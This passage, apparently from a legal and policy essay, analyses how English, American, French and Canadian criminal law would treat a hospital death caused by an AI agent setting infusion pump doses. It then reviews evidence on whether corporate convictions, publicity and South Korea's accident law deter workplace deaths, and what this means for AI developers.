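In England, prosecutors would use the 2007 Act. The hospital company plainly owed its patient a duty of care, and the head of operations counts as senior management. Jurors could consider together the three-minute target, the category of order that needed no confirmation, the lack of any simple way for nurses to report odd changes, and the end of the pharmacists' review. The strongest evidence would probably be the log, which suggests that without the review, a potentially fatal dose would reach the wards about once every two months. The company had the log but did not look at it before ending the review. The defence would argue that managers kept one check and relied on a low error rate, which might persuade some jurors that the breach was serious but not gross.

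If the manslaughter charge failed, a safety charge would probably succeed, because the company could, at modest cost, have kept the review for its most dangerous drugs. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, can also prosecute for the separate offence of unsafe care when a patient dies. The senior manager rule makes no difference unless a jury finds the head of operations guilty.

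American prosecutors would have to concentrate on her from the start. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code, she is senior enough for her crime to count as the company's, but she must have committed one. She did not consciously disregard a risk of death, so a charge based on recklessness should fail. Negligent homicide is more promising, since a jury could find that she should have asked what the corrections had prevented. A jury convicted the sewage company in Arizona of that offence, but its managers knew that the gas could kill. In a state that applies respondeat superior to homicide, prosecutors could look for a guilty employee of any rank, but they would find only a nurse who fixed two mistakes and forgot to report them. Adding the pharmacists' knowledge to the nurse's would at most prove what the company knew, not that any person was reckless.

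The French rules suit this case much better. The head of operations might be too junior to count as the company's representative, but if the board has delegated enough power to her, a court can convict the company for her ordinary carelessness even if it acquits her. Prosecutors would also find it easier to prove that the causal link is certain than they did after the Air France crash, because the experts agree that a pharmacist would have stopped the dose.

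In Canada, section 22.1 would let a court combine the conduct of the nurse and the head of operations. A single person who had seen the agent make strange changes, then removed the only review of its work and left it running, would look much more culpable than either of them does alone. The court would still have to decide whether the combined conduct showed a reckless disregard for life, and whether the head of operations departed markedly from a reasonable standard. Judges disagree about fault even in simpler cases. In October 2026, a divided Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial for a driver acquitted after a fatal crash, because the majority thought the trial judge had analysed mens rea wrongly (Mach, *Split SCC orders new trial for driver acquitted after causing fatal car accident*, 2026).

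### The developer's share of the fault

Both companies can be guilty of an offence for the same death. A civil court may have to divide responsibility between them, for example 70% to one and 30% to the other, but a criminal court only has to decide whether each one committed the offence.

It still helps to work out which company controlled what. Mukherjee and Chang suggest drawing a graph of how the people, organisations and AI systems in a case affected each other, so that a court can trace fault to the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the deployer or the user. In the hospital case, one line would run from the developer to the model's tendency to skip confirmations. Three would run from the hospital company to the target it set, the category of order it exempted from confirmation, and its decision to end the review. The number of lines does not measure blame, because one terrible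 decision can outweigh several small ones. But the hospital company could have prevented the death on its own by changing any of its three decisions.

The developer's main fault was never comparing its test results with its customer list. If the engineer had known what the sales staff knew, he would probably have warned the hospital. In England, a jury could treat this as bad management under the 2007 Act, provided the judge accepted that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The judge seems likely to accept this if the developer sold the agent for use with infusion pumps, since patients are the obvious people to be hurt if it fails. But nine failures in 2,000 runs of an exercise about supplies may not be enough to make the breach gross, and prosecutors would have to show that senior management was substantially to blame for the failure to compare the results with the list.

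French prosecutors would need to prove only ordinary negligence by one of the developer's organs or representatives. Causation would be difficult to prove, because the hospital company was under pressure to save time and might have ignored a warning. If its managers testified that they would have brought back the pharmacists at once, the causal link would look much stronger, but they would have an obvious reason to say so.

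A Canadian court could combine the engineer's conduct with the sales staff's. It would also have to find that a senior officer fell far short of a reasonable standard, but on these facts nobody senior had heard about the problem. In the United States the case would end sooner, because no one at the developer was aware of a risk to life or grossly careless in missing it.

### If a senior manager had signed off the warning

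Suppose the engineer had sent his report to the hospital company, and the head of operations had written on it, "Accept until the next update." She would have known that the agent set doses, that it sometimes skipped checks and that no pharmacist was reviewing its work. She could no longer rely on *Rose*, and a jury could well convict her of gross negligence manslaughter. The company would very likely be guilty under the 2007 Act. In the United States, prosecutors could charge both of them with reckless manslaughter. In France, she could be personally guilty because she exposed patients to a grave risk she could not have been unaware of.

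It would still not be murder in England. Ashton explains that if a defendant denies intention, a jury may infer it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The defendant in this example accepted a risk that would harm very few patients.

If a senior executive at the developer had signed the report and kept it from customers, the developer would face most of the risk of criminal liability instead. The hospital company would still have to explain why it ended the review, but it could fairly say that the developer had hidden the model's worst fault from it.

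### If nobody had any warning

If there had been no odd changes, test report or near-fatal doses, and both companies had tested the agent thoroughly, homicide charges should fail in all four countries. Nobody could have foreseen an obvious risk of death, and even in France prosecutors would have no negligence to prove.

The English safety charge might still succeed, because the hospital company would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A dose limit on the pump itself, which no software could raise, might have saved the man at very little cost, and fitting one would not have required anyone to predict the AI agent's behaviour. If the pump already had a sensible limit and the dose was below it, the company would probably be acquitted of this charge too, and the criminal law would treat the death as an accident.

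### If the hospital company had removed the developer's safeguards

Suppose the developer had supplied the agent with a lock that kept the pump at its old rate until a nurse confirmed the new one, and the hospital company's staff had turned the lock off to meet the three-minute target. *Kennedy* could then protect the developer, because the staff knew what the lock was for and made a free and deliberate choice to disable it. The developer would be much harder to blame for anything it did earlier.

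That defence depends on what the staff knew. If the manual called the lock an "optional workflow setting" and did not mention overdoses, their choice was not properly informed. The developer's position would also be weaker if its records showed that several hospitals had turned the lock off and it had done nothing, though prosecutors would have to show that it had a duty to act.

The disabled lock would be damaging evidence that the hospital company committed a gross breach. Prosecutors would want to know who ordered the lock disabled. If a technician did it alone, against company rules, the company could argue that senior management was not substantially to blame. That argument would be much weaker if the head of operations had told him to find a way to meet the target.

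### If a stranger had modified an open model

In the last version, the developer publishes its model free for anyone to download and change. A stranger removes the training that makes it wait for confirmation and posts the result online as a faster version. The hospital company downloads the modified model and connects it to the pumps.

The developer would almost certainly be acquitted in England. It could easily have foreseen that people would modify the model, but under *Kennedy* a free and informed act can break the chain of causation even if it was likely. The developer also had no dealings with the hospital and no way of withdrawing the copy. American courts give more weight to foreseeability, so a prosecutor there might argue that the developer should have expected a dangerous version to reach a hospital. The argument would be weak unless the developer had specific evidence that this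 was happening.

The stranger's liability would depend largely on what he knew. If he thought people would use his version to schedule meetings, he had no reason to foresee a death. If he advertised it to hospitals, he could be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, though prosecutors would first have to find him and establish that he owed patients a duty of care. If he altered it to kill patients, he is guilty of murder, and the staff who installed it without knowing this are innocent.

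The hospital company would be the main defendant in the first two situations. It let an anonymous person's software control morphine, and jurors could think that was grossly negligent without understanding AI.

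## Do convictions of companies prevent deaths?

There is little good evidence that convicting companies prevents deaths, partly because courts convict them too rarely for researchers to measure the effect. The evidence is somewhat better for inspections, publicity and combinations of measures. The table lists the outcomes of the main accident cases in England, Canada, France and the United States.

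| Disaster | Deaths | Main charge against a company | Result | Criminal penalty | Years from death to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987 | 193 | Manslaughter | Acquitted | None | 3.6 |
| Westray mine, 1992 | 26 | Manslaughter and criminal negligence | Dropped in 1998 | None | No verdict |
| Lyme Bay canoeing trip, 1993 | 4 | Manslaughter | Company and managing director convicted | £60,000; two years in prison for the director after appeal | 1.7 |
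| Southall rail crash, 1997 | 7 | Manslaughter, then a safety offence | Guilty plea to the safety offence only | £1.5 million | About 2 |
| Hatfield rail crash, 2000 | 4 | Manslaughter and safety offences | Two companies guilty of safety offences only | £3.5 million and, after appeal, £7.5 million | About 5 |
| Cotswold Geotechnical, 2008 | 1 | Corporate manslaughter | Convicted | £385,000 | 2.4 |
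| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 | Involuntary homicide | Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026, further appeal announced | €225,000 for each of two companies | 14 to the acquittal, 17 to the conviction |
| San Bruno gas explosion, 2010 | 8 | Pipeline safety offences and obstruction | Convicted | $3 million and five years of probation | 5.9 |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | 1 | None | Driver pleaded guilty to endangerment | Three years of probation for the driver | 5.3 |
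| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Conspiracy to defraud | Dismissed in 2025 | $243.6 million under an agreement | No verdict |
| Camp Fire, 2018 | 85 | Involuntary manslaughter | Guilty plea | About $3.5 million | 1.6 |

In at least five of these cases, the company had received a warning or recorded similar incidents before anyone died. The fines bear little relation to the number of deaths, at £2.75 million per death for Hatfield and about €2,000 per death for Flight 447. Peter Kite, who ran the canoeing company, is the only defendant in the table who went to prison.

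The cases differ most in how long they took. Courts reached a result within about two and a half years when the company was small or pleaded guilty, but took three and a half to 17 years when a large company fought the main charge to a verdict.

### What a penalty has to cost

In the usual economic model, a company weighs the money it saves by taking a risk against the penalty it might face. The penalty deters the company if its probability multiplied by its size exceeds the saving. The probability is often low because someone has to die, prosecutors have to charge the company, and a court has to convict it.

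Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a warehouse firm with an annual turnover of £1 billion can save £400,000 by leaving out a separate emergency stop for its AI-driven forklifts. This raises the chance that a forklift kills someone by 5 percentage points. If 40% of such deaths lead to a conviction of the firm, its chance of conviction rises by 2 percentage points. The operations director makes the decision and would earn a £10,000 bonus for the saving. She is harder to convict than the firm, so her chance of going to prison rises by only 0.5 percentage points, but she would pay £3 million to avoid prison.

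| Penalty | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Gain from taking the risk | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of £1 million for the firm | 2% | £1 million | £20,000 | £400,000 | No |
| Fine of 5% of the firm's turnover | 2% | £50 million | £1 million | £400,000 | Yes |
| Prison for the director | 0.5% | £3 million | £15,000 | £10,000 | Yes |

A fixed fine would have to reach £20 million to match the firm's saving. Prison is the least likely of the three penalties, but it still deters the director because she weighs it against her own bonus rather than the firm's saving.

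Delay and leniency can remove this deterrent. If the firm paid the £50 million fine after 17 years, the time it took to convict Air France, the fine would be worth about £13.5 million today at a discount rate of 8%. Its expected cost would fall to £270,000, and the firm would again save money by leaving out the emergency stop. If judges suspended six in seven prison sentences, the director's expected cost would fall to about £2,100, not counting the harm a conviction would do to her career.

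The model leaves out compensation, which can be much larger than a fine. PG&E agreed to pay $13.5 billion to victims of the Camp Fire and other fires, nearly 4,000 times its fine for manslaughter. A company that isn't deterred by billions in compensation will hardly change its behaviour to avoid a few million more in fines.

This argument also assumes that someone compares the cost of a precaution with the penalty. The ferry managers who joked about warning lights probably never made that comparison, since the lights would have cost so little. Fear of punishment could have helped only by making them take the danger seriously.

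### What researchers have found about punishing companies

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration research network, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections, punishments and other official measures against corporate crime. They sorted the studies by type of measure and by whether they covered individuals, companies or whole areas, then calculated average effects where they had enough data.

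Studies of companies have found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment. In ten studies that compared companies at one point in time, the average correlation between punishment and less offending was 0.083 (95% confidence interval -0.02 to 0.18). Because that interval includes zero, chance could explain the result. In two studies that followed companies over time, the average was -0.053, which would mean slightly more offending, but chance could explain that too.

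Combinations of measures did a little better. Across six studies of companies, the average correlation was 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That explains only about 1% of the variation in offending. The studies also compared companies at one point in time, which makes them poor at separating cause from effect.

The review doesn't show that punishment fails, because most of its averages rest on fewer than ten studies and the interval for punishment includes a modest benefit. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, which could make punishment look useless even if it works. But Simpson and her co-authors found that weaker study designs tended to show stronger deterrence, so some of the encouraging results may overstate the effect. Only about 7% of the results concerned workplace safety law, and nearly half concerned environmental crime.

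A later analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred them consistently. The researchers thought regular inspections with some education or cooperation could have a substantial effect. In 2020 they published *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a plan for a full update of the review, but no finished update appears to have followed.

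*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Some companies never offended, many offended occasionally, and others offended repeatedly. But companies rarely face criminal sanctions, and mostly deal with regulators or civil claims instead. Researchers therefore have few convictions to study, and fewer still that followed a death, which helps explain why the evidence on convictions is so thin.

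### South Korea threatens bosses with prison

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is closer to the director's penalty in the model. It took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects, and two years later for smaller workplaces, except those with fewer than five employees. If a worker dies because the person in charge of the business failed in their safety duties, that person faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, roughly $700,000, according to Bizhankook's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*.

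Workplace deaths have fallen since then. The labour ministry's unofficial count for 2021 was 683, as the Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Deaths fell to 644 in 2022 and 598 in 2023, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, but the government would not credit the Act. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives figures for the first nine months of each year:

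| January to September | Workplace deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

The fall began long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) uses a broader count based on compensation insurance, which shows the death rate falling from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. Deaths in construction, the deadliest industry, fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, but the industry also shrank after the Act took effect. Bizhankook reports that the number of building projects started fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024.

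Park, Woo and Lee partly addressed this problem by comparing businesses covered by the Act with smaller ones not yet covered, from 2017 to 2023. If the Act worked, deaths should have fallen faster in the covered businesses. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide, though rates of occupational disease fell in construction. Two years is a short time to detect an effect, and smaller businesses may have started preparing early, which would hide some of the benefit.

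An evaluation in August 2025 by the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. It is doubtful that the Act caused that fall, since it began to cover those workplaces two years after the larger ones.

The same evaluation suggests that bosses had less to fear than the wording of the Act implies:

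- Of 1,252 cases, 917 were still under investigation.
- Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, about three times the usual rate in criminal cases.
- They suspended 85.7% of prison sentences.
- The average fine was 72.8 million won, roughly $50,000.

Sentences do not seem to have become much harsher since. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of 39 executives and managers whose convictions over serious workplace accidents became final in the first half of 2026, one went straight to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. A construction workers' union complained that courts had not punished any of the large builders with repeated deaths. Because South Korea has threatened prison more than it has imposed it, we can't tell from its results what regular prison sentences would do.

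Deaths fell 20% in 2026, the most encouraging figure so far. Xinhua attributes the fall to stricter government inspections and stronger workplace safety measures. The Act is unlikely to have caused a sudden improvement in its fifth year, when most sentences were still suspended. But it may have made managers take the inspectors more seriously, which would fit the finding that combinations of measures work best.

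South Korea's parliament passed an amendment on 1 October 2026 that lets the government impose an additional penalty of up to 5% of a company's operating profit if its safety breaches kill three or more workers within a year. Kim (2026) reports in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'* that opponents feared the new penalties would bankrupt companies and destroy jobs, while supporters replied that very few companies have three such deaths in a year. Five per cent of profit is usually far less than 5% of turnover. If the warehouse firm in the model made a profit of £50 million, the maximum penalty would be £2.5 million, and a 2% chance of paying it would not deter the firm.

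### British deaths were already falling

Supporters of Britain's 2007 Act could point out that deaths at work have fallen a lot since it passed. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, counted 217 workers killed in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26 (*Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026*).

But deaths had fallen faster before the Act. They fell 55% in about 24 years, from 495 in 1981 to 223 in 2004/05, compared with 42% in the 20 years after 2005/06. The HSE says the decline in the death rate has slowed recently. These figures don't appear to show a sudden improvement when the Act came into force in April 2008.

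Researchers cannot compare British employers covered by the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 with a similar group that was not, so they cannot tell how many people would have died without it. The number of deaths could also have been affected by the move from heavy industry to office work, by safer machines, and by the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which remained in force. There are only about two corporate manslaughter convictions a year, so they would need to have a very strong effect on other companies to show up in national figures.

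The HSE's count misses many of the deaths that AI might cause because it leaves out accidents at sea, in the air and on public roads. It would not include another ferry disaster like the Herald of Free Enterprise, or a death caused by a driverless car. A separate figure for members of the public killed, 104 in 2025/26, leaves out most deaths of hospital patients in England.

### A press release worth 210 inspections

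The most convincing study is about publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000 for safety violations. It sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's cutoff for publicising fines to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA publicised only the larger fine. If nearby workplaces then improved more where OSHA had issued a press release, publicity was probably the reason.

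JLC's *Study* reports that compliance at other workplaces improved by 73%, and Johnson found that they also had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson thinks employers mainly wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

Johnson studied injuries and safety violations, which are much more common than deaths, and the penalties OSHA publicised were not criminal convictions. The American Economic Association also notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect today. Still, the study is good evidence that companies respond when another company is publicly penalised. It also supports using the orders under Britain's 2007 Act that make a convicted organisation publicise its crime, because the most important audience may be other companies' staff.

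### PG&E's second disaster

PG&E is the obvious example of punishment failing to make a company safer. A jury convicted it after the San Bruno pipeline explosion, and a judge put it on probation with an outside monitor. Less than two years into that probation, it caused the Camp Fire.

That is evidence against relying on convictions, but it doesn't prove that they never work. The fine was only $3 million, so the model would not predict much deterrence. The convictions concerned gas pipelines, whereas the fire started on an electricity line. The monitor may have prevented another gas explosion, but there is no way to know. PG&E is also a regulated utility whose customers can't easily go elsewhere, so it had less to fear from a bad reputation than most companies.

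### Can prosecution make companies less safe?

An old objection to fining companies is that shareholders pay for what managers did. Most shareholders could not have prevented the death, and the manager responsible may have left with a bonus. But shareholders also benefit when a company saves money by spending too little on safety, and large investors can press the board to spend more. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to think fines are insufficient than to think courts should never impose them.

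Imprisoning executives would punish the people who made the decision. It can also lead executives to protect themselves first. Within weeks of the South Korean Act taking effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported complaints that companies were preparing documents to shield their bosses. An industrial safety specialist later told Bizhankook that companies had, on paper, created the safety departments the law required, but that these weren't working properly on building sites.

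The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that when a company looks for wrongdoing, it prevents some of it but also creates evidence that prosecutors can use. Suppose the warehouse firm has a 5% chance of a fatal accident if it never reads its forklifts' logs, and prosecutors would convict it after only 20% of such accidents because they would have little proof. Its overall chance of conviction is 1%. If it reads the logs, the chance of an accident falls to 3%, but prosecutors can now show what managers knew and would convict it after 60% of accidents. Its overall chance of conviction rises to 1.8%, even though fatal accidents have become less likely.

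Larger fines would make this worse, because the firm would have more to lose by looking. One solution is to fine a company much less, or nothing, when it finds a danger, reports it and fixes it. Another is to punish the failure to look. If not reading the logs were strong evidence of guilt, ignorance would no longer be the safer choice. Section 3 of the 1974 Act already partly does this, because it makes the company prove its precautions. The *Rose* rule has the opposite effect for individuals accused of manslaughter.

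Fear of prosecution could also stop staff from reporting accidents and near misses. If Air France's pilots had expected their reports of iced speed probes to help convict a colleague, they might have filed fewer. The nurse in the hospital example would have done more good by reporting the two odd changes than by quietly correcting them, but he might stay silent if he thought the mistakes were his own.

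The best reply is to treat honestly reporting a mistake very differently from hiding it. Many aviation authorities already try to protect people who report honest errors, while still allowing reckless behaviour to be punished. Companies also risk punishment under Britain's 2024 Act if they withhold safety information about self-driving vehicles. Under the South Korean amendment, people who report safety violations will receive rewards. These measures don't remove the tension completely, because a frank report may still lead investigators to someone who was grossly negligent.

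Unlike a fine, probation lets a court order a company to change how it works and appoint someone to check. PG&E's case shows that the order has to cover the relevant danger, because a monitor who checks pipelines does little to make power lines safer. Similarly, a monitor who checks a company's chatbot might do little to make its forklift agent safer.

### What carries over to AI companies

Some of this evidence probably applies even more strongly to AI developers. There are only a few leading developers and they watch each other closely, so news of one's conviction would reach the boards of all the others within a day. Their engineers can also easily find other jobs, so if Johnson is right that employers fear their workers' reactions, bad publicity about a death could hurt a developer more than the fine. But with so few companies and so few deaths, researchers won't be able to test this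 the way Johnson tested OSHA's press releases.

Fixed fines seem to do almost nothing to deter a large developer. For the worst corporate manslaughter cases, English sentencing guidelines give large organisations a starting point of £7.5 million and a range up to £20 million, although courts can go higher for very large ones. For a developer with annual revenue of £20 billion, £20 million is less than nine hours' revenue. If releasing a model three months early were worth £500 million and the chance of a conviction were 2%, the fine would have to exceed £25 billion to deter the company. A fine that large might destroy it, which is one reason to make the executive who approves the release personally liable as well.

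Agents' detailed logs should make convictions more likely, because prosecutors can often use them to reconstruct what an agent did and what its developer could have seen. But the logs also make Arlen's problem worse, because developers decide how much to log, how long to keep it and who reads it, and a badly designed law could give them a reason to record less. A legal duty to keep safety logs and review serious alerts would remove much of that choice.

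Rapid release also weakens punishment, because a court that took five years to reach a verdict might be judging a model that the developer had replaced many times and that few of its current staff had worked on. The conviction could still influence how the company tests new models, but an order to fix the old one would be pointless. Regulators who can demand changes within days would matter more, and a judge could set probation terms for the release process instead of for one model.

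The hardest problem is that the worst harm might come before the first trial. No court appears to have convicted an AI developer over a death, so executives can only guess how likely a conviction is, and they may reasonably guess that the chance is low. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a fine stops growing once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt it. The owner of the Westray mine was already insolvent when prosecutors gave up on the case. The threat of a homicide trial is a weak safeguard by itself against an AI system that could kill thousands of people. Offences that don't require a death, such as exposing people to risk or hiding a danger from a regulator, give prosecutors a chance to act before anyone dies, provided inspectors can see enough of what developers are doing to detect these offences.
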